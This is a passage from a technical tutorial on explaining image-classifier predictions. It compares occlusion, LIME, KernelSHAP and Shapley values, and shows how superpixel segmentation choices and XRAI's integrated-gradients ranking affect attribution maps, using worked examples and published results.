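where E means the average over random copies. Half of the copies contain region j, so this equals the average score with the region minus the average score without it. In other words, the coefficient is the average drop from hiding region j, taken over every combination of the other regions. Occlusion measures the same drop for only one combination, the one in which everything else is visible.

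### LIME on the two test functions

In the both-needed picture, hiding the dog's head (region 1) lowers the score by 1 if the body (region 2) is visible and has no effect otherwise. The body is visible in half of the copies, so the head's coefficient at a very large bandwidth is ½. The body's coefficient is also ½, and the lawn's (region 3) is 0.

In the either-enough picture, hiding one dog lowers the score only if the other dog is also missing. The other dog is missing in half of the copies, so the coefficients are again (½, ½, 0), and LIME gives the two functions identical maps. Occlusion gave them different maps, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), although the blank map misleadingly scored both dogs at zero.

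The complete fitted formulas are −¼ + ½z1 + ½z2 for the both-needed function and ¼ + ½z1 + ½z2 for the either-enough function:

| Regions present | Both-needed: true score | Both-needed: fitted | Either-enough: true score | Either-enough: fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | ¾ | 1 | 1¼ |
| only 1 or only 2 | 0 | ¼ | 1 | ¾ |
| neither | 0 | −¼ | 0 | ¼ |

Both formulas are off by ¼ for every copy and have an R² of ⅔, so checking the fit would not distinguish the functions either. The formulas differ only in the constant β_0, which LIME's display leaves out.

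When there are very few regions, a smaller bandwidth helps distinguish a classifier that needs both regions from one that needs only either. At the default of 0.25, the head and body would get about 0.77 each in the three-region picture, and the two dogs about 0.23 each, because copies with little missing get more weight. The advantage disappears in a realistic photograph. If only 2 of 60 superpixels matter, their coefficients are about 0.51 when the classifier needs both and 0.49 when either is enough. With 1,000 copies, each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.016, enough to hide the difference.

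Sokol and Flach replace the linear formula with a regression tree, which can represent such combinations. A tree that first checks region 1 and then region 2 reproduces either test function exactly. The user then has to read the branches of the tree, because the information no longer fits into one number per region.

LIME's averaging still gives it an advantage over removing one thing at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on product-review classifiers that used at most ten words for any prediction, so the important words were known. LIME recovered more than 90% of them on average. A simpler procedure that removed the most influential word at each step did much worse on decision trees, because removing a single word often left the prediction unchanged. Removing one part at a time fails on the either-enough function for the same reason.

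### Evidence spread over many regions

Now suppose the classifier needs all three regions at once. Hiding one region changes the score only if the other two are visible, which is true of a quarter of the copies. At a very large bandwidth, each region therefore gets a coefficient of ¼. The coefficients add up to ¾, although hiding all three regions lowers the score by 1.

Garreau and Mardaoui proved the general rule for a simple shape detector, which outputs 1 if every pixel in a certain shape is bright enough and 0 otherwise. When the shape is spread over p superpixels, each one gets a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1). They ran LIME five times on a handwritten digit, with 1,000 copies per run, and the measured coefficients matched the prediction. The coefficients did not depend on how much of the shape lay in each superpixel, so if a few pixels crossed into a second superpixel, both got ½.

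The total, p/2^(p−1), shrinks quickly, from about 0.31 for five superpixels to 0.02 for ten. This shrinkage does no harm if nothing else in the image affects the score, because LIME's display depends only on the order of the coefficients. But ten necessary parts of a dog, each with a coefficient of 0.002, can rank below a background patch that shifts the score by one percentage point on its own.

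Redundant evidence gets a smaller weight in the same way. If any one of three dogs is enough for the full score, hiding a dog changes the score only when the other two are also hidden. That happens in a quarter of the random removals, so each dog gets a weight of ¼.

### When removal changes nothing

LIME's average-colour fill avoids sharp black or grey shapes, but it may leave the picture almost unchanged.

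A linear classifier shows the problem exactly. Suppose the class score is Σ_u λ_u x_u, where x_u is the value of pixel u and λ_u is the classifier's weight for that pixel. Garreau and Mardaoui showed that the coefficient of superpixel j is then

β_j = Σ_(u in j) λ_u (x_u − x̄_u)

where x̄_u is the fill at pixel u. The bandwidth has no effect on this result. In a superpixel of one flat colour, the average colour equals the colour of every pixel, so every bracket is zero. The coefficient is zero however large the weights λ are, and even if this superpixel alone decides the output.

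Even a textured superpixel can get a coefficient of zero. If the classifier gives the same weight to every pixel in the superpixel, only their average brightness affects the score, and the fill preserves that average. The weighted differences between the original pixels and the fill then add up to zero, which makes the coefficient zero.

With a black fill, the formula becomes the sum of each pixel's value times its weight, so a bright, flat patch can get a large coefficient. A dark patch can get a small one because painting it black hardly changes it. For smooth networks, the coefficients resemble integrated gradients summed over each superpixel.

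Sokol and Flach list the places where filling a superpixel with its average colour hides least: skies and other plain surfaces, out-of-focus backgrounds, and superpixels so small that their pixels are all alike. The fill can also preserve an object's outline, because neighbouring superpixels have slightly different averages. This may have helped the network in the husky photograph. When all but one of the segments were filled with their average colours, the probability of "Eskimo dog" was 77%. When the same segments were black, it was 9%, and the network gave higher probabilities to "Siberian husky" (59%) and "chihuahua" (17%). The same two segments scored highest with either fill, but in the opposite order.

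Other simple colours don't solve the problem. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight fills on a photograph of an adhesive bandage, including black, the average colour of the image and the average colour of the neighbouring superpixels. None of the maps ranked the bandage first. The researchers believe it should have ranked first because the classifier's gradients were large there, but that is only suggestive evidence.

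Their method, LILI, fills the removed superpixels with an inpainter called LaMa, and its map did put the bandage first. They also had to enlarge each hole by a few pixels, because superpixel boundaries often leave a thin rim of the object behind. In a picture of rose hips, that rim was enough for LaMa to paint the fruit back in. On 100 photographs, LILI did better than ordinary LIME in a test that crops the image to the marked area and runs the classifier on the crop. It took about 12 seconds per image, compared with 4.4 seconds for LIME.

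### KernelSHAP: the same regression with other weights

LIME's weights are a rule of thumb, and different weights give different coefficients. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) explains that some weights make the coefficients equal to known quantities from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, found the weights that produce Shapley values and called the resulting method KernelSHAP.

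The Shapley value is a way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For an image, start with every region hidden and reveal the regions one at a time in a random order. Credit each region with the change in the class score at the moment it appears, then average its credit over all possible orders. As a formula,

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ f(S with j) − f(S) ]

S runs over every set of regions without region j, |S| is the number of regions in S, and f(S) is the score when only those regions are visible. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the regions in which exactly the regions in S come before j.

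KernelSHAP gets the same values from a regression without a ridge penalty, in which a copy with k visible regions has the weight

π(z) = (d − 1) / ( C(d, k) · k · (d − k) )

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k regions out of d. The formula divides by zero when k is 0 or d, which amounts to an infinite weight. The linear formula must therefore match the classifier exactly on the empty image and on the full one. As a result, the attributions add up to the score of the full image minus the score of the empty one, a property called completeness.

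Unlike LIME's weights, these weights are symmetric, so a copy with one visible region counts as much as a copy with one hidden region. They are also larger for copies with nearly all regions hidden or nearly all visible. With 60 regions, all the copies that show exactly one region have a combined weight of 1, compared with 0.07 for all those that show exactly 30.

In the both-needed picture, the score jumps from 0 to 1 when the later of the head and the body appears. Each is the later one in half of the orders, so each gets ½. In the either-enough picture, the score jumps when the earlier of the two dogs appears, which again gives ½ each. Like LIME, Shapley values therefore fail to distinguish the test functions. If the classifier needs all three regions, the last one to appear gets all the credit in each order. Each region is last in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the credit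 overall.

| Classifier | Occlusion | LIME (very large bandwidth) | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| needs regions 1 and 2 | (1, 1, 0) | (½, ½, 0) | (½, ½, 0) |
| needs region 1 or 2 | (0, 0, 0) | (½, ½, 0) | (½, ½, 0) |
| needs all three | (1, 1, 1) | (¼, ¼, ¼) | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) |
| needs any one of three | (0, 0, 0) | (¼, ¼, ¼) | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) |

If p regions are all necessary, each gets a Shapley value of 1/p, compared with 1/2^(p−1) from LIME. Ten necessary parts of a dog would each get a Shapley value of 0.1 and could no longer rank below a patch with a minor effect.

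Lundberg and Lee argue for Shapley values by proving that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The first is completeness, and the second is that a feature missing from the input gets no credit. The third is consistency, which means that if a region adds at least as much to the score in classifier A as in classifier B, whatever else is visible, its attribution must be at least as large for A.

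They also asked people to divide credit in small stories. In one, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and earned $5 together, because the payment depended only on the best result. The Shapley division is $3, $2 and $0. Across two such stories, people's answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with LIME. This is a good reason to use Shapley values to divide credit, but not to read them as predictions of how much the score will fall when a part is hidden. In the both-needed picture, for example, the head gets ½, but hiding it lowers the score by 1.

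KernelSHAP also shares two of LIME's difficulties. Sarpong and Commey stress that its results are only as good as the method used to represent a missing region, so the choice of fill matters as much as it does in LIME. Exact values require scoring every possible copy of the image, and 60 superpixels give 2⁶⁰ copies, or about 10¹⁸. In practice users score a random sample of them, which introduces sampling error.

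### Different maps from repeated runs

Two runs of LIME on the same image can give different maps, because each run makes its own random copies. *Green LIME* (2025) describes this instability as the most frequent criticism of the method. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeat exactly, but Sokol and Flach call this an illusion of stability, since another seed would give another map.

When all copies have equal weight, the standard error of a coefficient is roughly 2r/√n, where n is the number of copies and r is the typical error of the linear formula. In the test functions r is ¼, so 1,000 copies give a standard error of about 0.016. Halving the standard error takes four times as many copies. A poor linear fit also makes the coefficients noisier, because it increases r.

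Published measurements of the instability differ widely. Tan and colleagues ran LIME with ten seeds on each of 100 ImageNet photographs and compared the 20 highest-ranked superpixels. Even with more than 2,000 copies, the number of superpixels that two lists shared, divided by the number in at least one of them, averaged about 0.4, which means the lists shared about 11 of their 20 superpixels. Lindl and colleagues also ran LIME ten times on each of 100 ImageNet photographs, but measured how consistently the runs ranked the ten strongest superpixels. The average was 0.89 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

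Part of the gap comes from which superpixels they compared. The strongest are the easiest to rank consistently, while a list of 20 out of about 60 includes many with coefficients close to zero, whose order is largely due to chance.

The weights may explain the rest. Tan and colleagues blame the instability on weights so small that the ridge penalty outweighs the data. Their distance depends on the number of removed superpixels, and at a bandwidth of 0.25, removing one superpixel cuts a copy's weight to about one ten-millionth. With the cosine distance in LIME's default settings, a copy missing half its superpixels still has a weight of 0.50. Their diagnosis therefore does not apply to those settings, and 0.89 is probably the better guide for someone who runs the standard software on photographs.

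The number of regions also affects stability. Telnoff and colleagues ran LIME repeatedly on scanned documents and found that the average rank correlation between runs was 0.43 with quickshift superpixels and 0.98 with a grid of 16 rectangles. With fewer regions, LIME has fewer coefficients to estimate from the same number of image copies.

Researchers have proposed several repairs:

- S-LIME uses a statistical test to decide how many copies it needs for a stable result. According to Tan and colleagues, this makes it much slower.
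- *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's many variants, describes a version that uses Bayesian regression. It can combine the data with prior beliefs about the coefficients, which steadies the result but also pulls it towards those beliefs.
- The same survey covers MPS-LIME, which treats neighbouring superpixels as linked and samples them in connected groups.
- GLIME, the method of Tan and colleagues, draws copies close to the original image more often and then counts all copies equally. In theory it approaches the same coefficients as weighted sampling. They report stable maps from only 200 to 400 copies.

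The GLIME result needs some caution. GLIME keeps each superpixel with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)), where σ is the bandwidth. At σ = 0.25, it removes about one superpixel in nine million, so 400 copies would almost certainly all be the untouched photograph. A map from such copies could be perfectly stable without containing any information about the regions. The sampling makes more sense at σ = 1, where GLIME keeps 73% of the superpixels.

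More realistic fills can make LIME less stable. In tests by Lindl and colleagues, agreement fell from 0.89 with average colours to 0.85 with LaMa and 0.72 with an older inpainter. An inpainter's fill for a superpixel depends on which other superpixels are missing.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether LIME's maps help people notice that a classifier is using the wrong evidence. They used their wolf and husky classifier, which they had deliberately trained badly on 20 photographs that showed every wolf on snow and every husky without snow. The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple linear model, with inputs from an early layer of Inception. It classified 60 further photographs as "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and as "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

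The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier labeled one husky on snow "wolf" and one wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's maps and answered the same questions. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

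| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Sokol and Flach question the role of snow in this example. Filling a patch of snow with its average colour leaves it off-white, so it still looks like snow and the change may hardly affect the network. But this would make the snow seem less important than it is, and LIME still marked it. The original paper also describes a grey fill, which would hide snow better. The evidence that the classifier relied on snow does not depend on LIME, since Ribeiro and colleagues chose the training photographs to produce that flaw and saw it in the predictions for the 60 further photographs.

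The result for the students is less certain because no control group looked at the ten photographs a second time without maps. Some of the 13 additional students who mentioned snow might have noticed it anyway. Snow is also an easy flaw to spot on a map of superpixels, since it covers a large area and is easy to name. The students saw no maps from a reliable classifier, so the study cannot show whether LIME would have lowered their trust in that one too.

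## How the division into regions changes the scores

LIME divides the image into superpixels before it runs the classifier. The division depends only on the picture and the settings of a segmentation algorithm, but it limits what the heatmap can show. If one superpixel contains both a dog's ear and part of the sofa behind it, LIME always removes the two together, so it can't separate their effects no matter how many altered copies it uses.

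### How three algorithms form regions

The LIME software offers three common algorithms:

- Quickshift, the default, treats each pixel as a point with a colour and a position. It estimates how crowded the neighbourhood of each point is, then links each pixel to the nearest one in a more crowded spot. It cuts links longer than a set limit, and the groups that remain are the superpixels. A higher limit or a wider neighbourhood gives fewer, larger superpixels, but the user cannot choose their number directly.
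- SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering) starts from a number of regions that the user requests. It places that many centres on a regular grid and assigns each pixel to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels and repeats the process.
- Felzenszwalb's graph-based method starts with every pixel as its own region. It goes through pairs of neighbouring pixels from the most similar to the least, and merges their regions if the difference at the boundary is small compared with the variation inside them. A scale setting controls how large a difference it tolerates. Higher values give larger regions, but sizes still vary widely within one image.

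In SLIC, "nearest" combines colour and position:

D = √( d_c² + m² (d_s/S)² )

Here d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance in pixels and S is the spacing of the grid. With 49 centres on a 224-pixel image, S is 32. The compactness setting m controls how much position counts. The regions are almost square when m is high and follow the colours closely when it is low.

### Merging and splitting a region

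Suppose a photograph shows a dog's head, a lead and a patch of lawn, and the score for "dog" is 0.6a + 0.4b, where a is 1 if the head is visible and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 if the lead is visible and 0 otherwise. The lawn has no effect. Because the effects add up, occlusion, LIME and Shapley values all give the head 0.6, the lead 0.4 and the lawn 0.

If the segmentation merges the head with the lawn, the combined region gets 0.6. It still ranks first, but the heatmap now colours the lawn as well. Methods that score regions per unit of area, as XRAI does, give a different order. If the head and the lead each cover 1,000 pixels and the lawn covers 3,000, the head alone scores 0.6 per 1,000 pixels and the lead scores 0.4. The head merged with the lawn scores only 0.15, so the lead ranks first after the merger.

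Merging can also cancel opposing effects. If the lawn lowered the score by 0.5, the merged region would get only 0.1, although each of its parts has a larger effect.

Now suppose the segmentation splits the head into two halves instead. The result depends on how the classifier combines them:

| The two halves of the head | Occlusion: half, half, lead | LIME (very large bandwidth) and Shapley values: half, half, lead |
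|---|---|---|
| add up equally | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |
| are both needed | 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |
| can replace each other | 0, 0, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |

The lead ranks first in five of the six cases, although the classifier relies more on the head. Showing only the top region would leave the head out in those five cases. Garreau and Mardaoui found that LIME's coefficients resemble sums over the pixels of each superpixel, which gives large regions an advantage.

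### Evidence from blood cells, documents and photographs

In an early comparison, *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50 to detect malaria in microscope images of blood cells. They took 85 infected cells that the network classified correctly, each with a single sign of infection, and marked the relevant area by hand. They then measured how well LIME's top superpixel overlapped with this area, dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered together.

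The average overlap was 0.52 with default quickshift, 0.86 with Felzenszwalb's method, 0.96 with SLIC and 0.98 with compact watershed, which grows compact regions outward from a set of starting points. But the researchers had tuned every algorithm except default quickshift to maximise this overlap. Tuning alone raised quickshift to 0.89, which closed most of the gap between the default and the best result. The test also assumes that the network used the area a person would mark.

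Scanned documents are harder for these algorithms because grouping pixels by colour breaks up words, columns and tables. Telnoff and colleagues trained their classifier on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They compared quickshift and SLIC with rectangular grids and with boxes that text-recognition software drew around text.

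Each ranking was checked in two ways. Deletion blacks out regions from the highest-ranked down and averages the class score over the steps, so a lower average is better. Insertion starts from a masked image and restores the regions in the same order, so a higher average is better.

| Regions | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| quickshift | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.59 | 0.13 |
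| text boxes only | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| text boxes and one region for the rest of the page | 0.18 | 0.36 |

Text boxes alone did best on both measures, but adding a single region for everything outside the boxes gave the worst deletion score. The text boxes therefore seem to do well partly because they leave the rest of the page out of the comparison. A map made only from text boxes also cannot show that the classifier relies on a logo or a ruled line.

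The clearest practical difference was in how LIME ranked the identification codes printed on the pages. Earlier research had found that many of these codes are specific to one category, and that classifiers lose accuracy when the codes are covered. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages, and LIME with text boxes ranked the code first on 15 of them. With SLIC, the code reached the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other ten was about 39. An engineer looking at the SLIC maps would probably have missed the classifier's reliance on the code.

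The researchers blame large superpixels that dilute the code with the paper around it. But merging a decisive region with an irrelevant one does not lower its LIME coefficient, as the example of the head and the lawn shows. More likely, SLIC split some codes between superpixels, or noise scrambled the ranking because LIME had so many coefficients to estimate. The comparison also favours text boxes, because it covers only pages where they ranked the code first. It cannot show how often SLIC found a code that the boxes missed.

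In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) tested over 300 combinations of segmentation, sampling and scoring formula on 1,000 ordinary photographs from ImageNet. They measured how much higher the class score stayed when the least important pixels were removed first than when the most important were. Replacing a 7 by 7 grid with about 49 SLIC superpixels raised the average difference from 15.0 to 17.4 percentage points for LIME's formula and from 15.8 to 18.0 for RISE's. On the grid, the results for the LIME, KernelSHAP, RISE and prediction difference analysis formulas differed by at most 1.2 points.

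The number of altered copies affected the score even more. Under random sampling, RISE's formula scored 16.0 with 50 copies and 25.6 with several thousand. Comparisons of LIME with RISE may therefore partly reflect differences in their default regions and sample sizes.

### Regions that follow objects

Segment Anything, a model that Meta released in 2023, outlines objects and their parts in almost any photograph. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) uses these outlines as regions for LIME. The outlines often overlap, since a car and its door each get one, so the method arranges them in a tree with the door below the car. It discards outlines smaller than 500 pixels, uses the top level of the tree as regions and gives any leftover pixels to the nearest region. The user can request a second round, which splits only the highest-scoring regions into their parts.

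*AttributionLab* (2023) compares these outlines with quickshift and Felzenszwalb regions in LIME, on VGG16 and a vision transformer. The maps based on Segment Anything look less noisy and closer to what people see in the picture. This comparison was made by eye, and the regions would have clean outlines whatever the classifier did.

A person can also draw the regions. In *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021), the user outlines an area, such as a skin lesion, or uploads an outline prepared by someone else. The tool divides the inside and outside into superpixels separately, so no superpixel crosses the outline. This helps when an object has blurred edges or is partly covered by branches, because colour-based algorithms often merge such objects with their surroundings.

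The researchers added increasing noise to ten images of handwritten digits and found that LIMEcraft's maps changed less than LIME's at high noise levels. This is partly because the hand-drawn outline stayed the same while LIME's regions changed. In a study with 20 people, LIMEcraft got better ratings than LIME on every question, and one of the largest gaps was on the choice of boundaries. Participants disagreed about whether they would use LIMEcraft in future.

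Regions that each cover a whole object have several advantages over superpixels. People can name a guitar or a windscreen, but not an irregular patch of brown. An image with the guitar removed is also easier to interpret than one with holes in several objects. LIME's coefficients are more stable too, because an image usually contains fewer objects than superpixels.

Object-shaped regions may not match how the classifier divides the picture. Suppose it recognises dogs only by their collars. If the smallest region is the whole dog, that region gets all the credit, and a reader of the map may conclude that the classifier recognises the dog itself. Hryniewska and colleagues accept that a doctor who does not notice a lesion will not outline it, which is a version of the same problem. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation people find intuitive may not match how the model works. Object-shaped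 regions are useful for testing whether a particular object matters, but less suitable for finding evidence that nobody expected the classifier to use.

### Regions formed from the model's gradients

Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, in *SWAG*, try to avoid this problem by using the classifier to form the regions. They first calculate a gradient score for every pixel with guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. They then add the difference in gradient score, d_g, to SLIC's distance:

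D = √( (d_c/w_c)² + (d_s/w_s)² + (d_g/w_g)² )

Each term has a weight w, and a smaller weight gives the term more influence. Pixels now tend to share a superpixel if they have similar gradient scores as well as similar colours. Another version drops the colour term. In both versions, the attribution of a superpixel is the average gradient score of its pixels.

The researchers also used these superpixels in LIME, with about 50 regions per image. On ResNet-50, LIME's deletion score improved from 0.126 with colour-based regions to 0.108 with colour and gradients, and to 0.099 with gradients alone.

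The deletion test favours methods that pick out small groups of sensitive pixels, as gradient-based regions do. Guided backpropagation without any regions scored 0.074, better than every region-based method in the study. When the researchers removed the highest-scoring pixels from the training images and retrained the network, gradient-only regions did slightly worse than the other two versions. Gradients also describe only the effect of small changes to the image, so regions built from them are not necessarily the units that the network uses. LIME loses one of its main advantages with these regions, because it then needs access to the model's gradients.

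Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman compare the two approaches in *Reasoning with trees* (2024). Their method, xAiTrees, builds a tree of regions from small patches up to the whole image, using either visible edges or the model's pixel scores. It hides each region above a minimum size and records the effect. Smaller regions then inherit importance from the larger ones that contain them, so a dog's eyes score higher than its owner's eyes if only the dog's face matters.

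One test used 512 photographs of cats and dogs and a VGG-16 network. Hiding the marked regions changed the predicted class in 63% of images when the tree was built from guided backpropagation, 51% when it was built from edges, and 7% for LIME. The effect per hidden pixel was about the same for the guided backpropagation tree as for LIME, and much smaller for the edge tree, so the trees probably changed more predictions because they hid larger areas.

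Gradient-based regions had done better in the hiding test, but regions that follow visible edges were much easier for people to interpret for two of the three biases tested. The researchers trained three networks on biased data, for example with photographs that showed cats only on cushions, and asked 34 volunteers what the highlighted areas showed. These maps came from different versions of the trees, which measured how far hiding a region moved an image down a ranking for its class. With the edge-based tree, 19%, 47% and 36% of the volunteers identified the three biases, compared with 0%, 26% and 39% with a tree based on integrated gradients.

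### Splitting regions only where it matters

A fixed segmentation forces the user to choose a region size before knowing where the evidence is. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, postpone that choice. Their method starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest value of

(colour range)² × area × √perimeter

calculated for the combined region. Merging continues until one region covers the image, and the record of all the mergers forms a binary tree. The method then works down from the top. At each step it splits the region with the largest total attribution, until it has used up a set number of classifier runs, such as 100 or 1,000.

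The attributions come from a relative of the Shapley value called the Owen value. When a region T splits into T₁ and T₂, the value of a pixel i in T₁ is

Ω_i(Q, T) = ½ Ω_i(Q ∪ T₂, T₁) + ½ Ω_i(Q, T₁)

where Q is the set of other regions already visible. The formula averages two cases, one with the neighbouring half visible and one with it hidden. Regions in other branches of the tree appear or disappear only as whole blocks, which saves a great many classifier runs.

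The tree saves work, but it also affects the scores. If a classifier needs all three regions of an image, Shapley values give each region ⅓. If the tree first splits the image into region 3 and a block containing regions 1 and 2, region 3 gets ½ and the other two get ¼ each. If regions 2 and 3 form the block instead, region 1 gets the ½. The classifier and the final regions are the same in both cases, and only the order in which the regions were merged differs.

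Rashid and colleagues compared this tree with one that cuts the image into rectangles. The colour-based tree did better on average across seven experiments, both on object overlap and on tests that remove or restore pixels. But with ResNet-50 on 574 photographs, the rectangles did slightly better on the test that restores pixels. In one experiment, the "classifier" measured how much of the object was visible, so the correct answer was known, but such a model favours regions that follow objects.

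They also asked 20 graduate students to rank the maps for four photographs. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the rankings, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and the rectangular tree in 6%. Only ShapBPT's lead over the rectangular tree was statistically significant at the 5% level. The students liked the sharp, uncluttered maps, which shows that the regions were easy to read but not that they were faithful.

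Segment Anything's outlines cannot replace this tree directly, because they overlap and do not always fit inside one another. The Owen formula needs regions that divide the image without gaps or overlaps at every level.

Adaptive splitting saves the most classifier runs on very large images. WaFR, the method in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026), starts with a 4 by 4 grid and hides each square in turn. It divides a square into four only if hiding it changes the score by more than a quarter of the largest change at that level. On artificial images 8,192 pixels wide, each with a single target, WaFR needed about 200 classifier runs to search down to 8-pixel squares. Hiding every 8-pixel square separately would take more than a million runs.

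Like occlusion, the search can miss redundant evidence. If either of two tumours in a tissue scan is enough for the full score, the search may never split the squares that contain them. WaFR adds a regression on 127 random combinations of hidden regions, which can give both tumours some credit, but only on a coarse 16 by 16 grid.

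## XRAI: ranking segments by integrated gradients per unit area

XRAI uses six segmentations of the image at once instead of relying on one. It scores every pixel with a method called integrated gradients, adds up the scores inside each segment and divides the sum by the segment's area. Unlike occlusion and LIME, it does this without hiding any regions. The name stands for "eXplanation with Ranked Area Integrals", according to Google Cloud's documentation, *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI*.

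### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients because an ordinary gradient can be zero for an input that matters. Their example is the one-input function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

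Integrated gradients starts from a baseline, a reference image that should contain no information, such as an all-black one. It fades the baseline gradually into the real image and takes the gradient at every stage. The attribution of input value i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here x is the image, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. The integral is the average gradient along the path, and the factor in front of it is the difference between the input's value in the image and its value in the baseline. In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is ½ and the difference is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the rise in the output. A colour pixel has three input values, and its score is the sum of their attributions.

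Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the exact value. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the classifier.

Like Shapley values, the attributions satisfy completeness:

Σ_i IG_i = f(x) − f(x′)

At each small step along the path, the score changes by the sum of each value's gradient times its change. Adding up the steps gives the total change in score from baseline to image. If the baseline's score is close to zero, the attributions add up to roughly the class score. Completeness can also be used to check the arithmetic. In its XRAI settings, updated in May 2026, Google Cloud advises users to start with 50 steps and add more, up to 100, until the sum is close enough to the difference in score.

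### A second baseline for dark pixels

If a pixel has the same colour as the baseline, x_i − x′_i is zero, and so is the attribution, however large the gradients are. With a black baseline, black pixels get zero and very dark ones usually get little. Kapishnikov and colleagues show this with a photograph of a black beetle, where the map marked the bright background and left the middle of the beetle blank. With a white baseline, white pixels would get zero instead.

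XRAI therefore calculates integrated gradients twice, once from a black baseline and once from a white one, and averages the results. For a pixel value x between 0 and 1, the distances to the two baselines are x and 1 − x, which add up to 1. A black pixel gets its whole attribution from the white baseline, while a mid-grey pixel is equally far from both. Pixels' attributions can still differ because their gradients differ. The averaged attributions add up to the image's score minus the mean score of the two baselines.

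Another option is to average over several baselines of random noise, so that no colour always gets zero attribution. Kapishnikov and colleagues rejected this because the map then changes from run to run. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, add that the intermediate images between noise and photograph can contain light and dark spots that are not in the photograph, and the network may respond to those spots. In their starfish example, a map made with noise baselines had marks well away from the animal.

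### Building the ranking

XRAI combines the pixel scores with the segments as follows:

1. Run Felzenszwalb's segmentation method six times, with scale settings of 50, 100, 150, 250, 500 and 1,200.
2. Discard segments smaller than 20 pixels.
3. Widen each remaining segment by 5 pixels.
4. Calculate the integrated gradients of every pixel from the black and white baselines.
5. Start with an empty mask, and calculate for each segment the gain from adding it to the mask.
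6. Add the segment with the highest gain. Recalculate the gains and repeat until the mask covers the image or no segments remain.

XRAI ranks pixels by the order in which they join the mask, and a user can stop at any share of the image. In the photograph of two goldfinches, the first 3% of the area contained one bird and the first 10% contained both.

Kapishnikov and colleagues widen the segments because their boundaries usually follow image edges, and the attributions on the two sides of a thin edge often belong together. Widening enlarges small segments proportionally more. A square of 20 by 20 pixels grows from 400 pixels to about 900, but a patch of 4 by 5 grows from 20 to about 200. If the added border has no attribution, the small patch's average score falls to about a tenth of its original value. XRAI can still find fairly small features. In a photograph of a Sussex spaniel, it picked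 out the eyes and the snout separately.

The gain of a segment s is

gain(s) = Σ_(i in s∖M) A_i / area(s∖M)

where M is the current mask, s∖M is the part of s that the mask does not yet cover, and A_i is the attribution of pixel i. Without the division, a segment could win simply by being large.

Suppose segment A covers 100 pixels and has a total attribution of 5. Segment B contains A, covers 400 pixels and has a total attribution of 12. Segment C lies elsewhere, covers 50 pixels and has a total attribution of 2.

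| Round | Gain of A | Gain of B | Gain of C | XRAI adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/100 = 0.05 | 12/400 = 0.03 | 2/50 = 0.04 | A |
| 2 | already in the mask | 7/300 = 0.023 | 2/50 = 0.04 | C |
| 3 | already in the mask | 7/300 = 0.023 | already in the mask | rest of B |

B comes last although it has the largest total attribution. Once A is in the mask, B can add only its remaining 300 pixels, which have a total of 7. That is more than three times the total for C, but the attribution per pixel is lower. The ranking therefore favours regions where attribution is concentrated, which is useful for finding compact evidence but misleading for finding the region with the largest total.

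The formula above is the subtraction rule. It appears in the paper's printed algorithm, but a footnote explains that the published results used a union rule instead, and that subtraction can work better. For details, it refers readers to the open-source code, which is now part of PAIR's *Saliency Library* (PAIR is a research group at Google). Under the union rule, the gain is the average attribution of the whole mask after the new segment joins it:

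gain(s) = Σ_(i in s∪M) A_i / area(s∪M)

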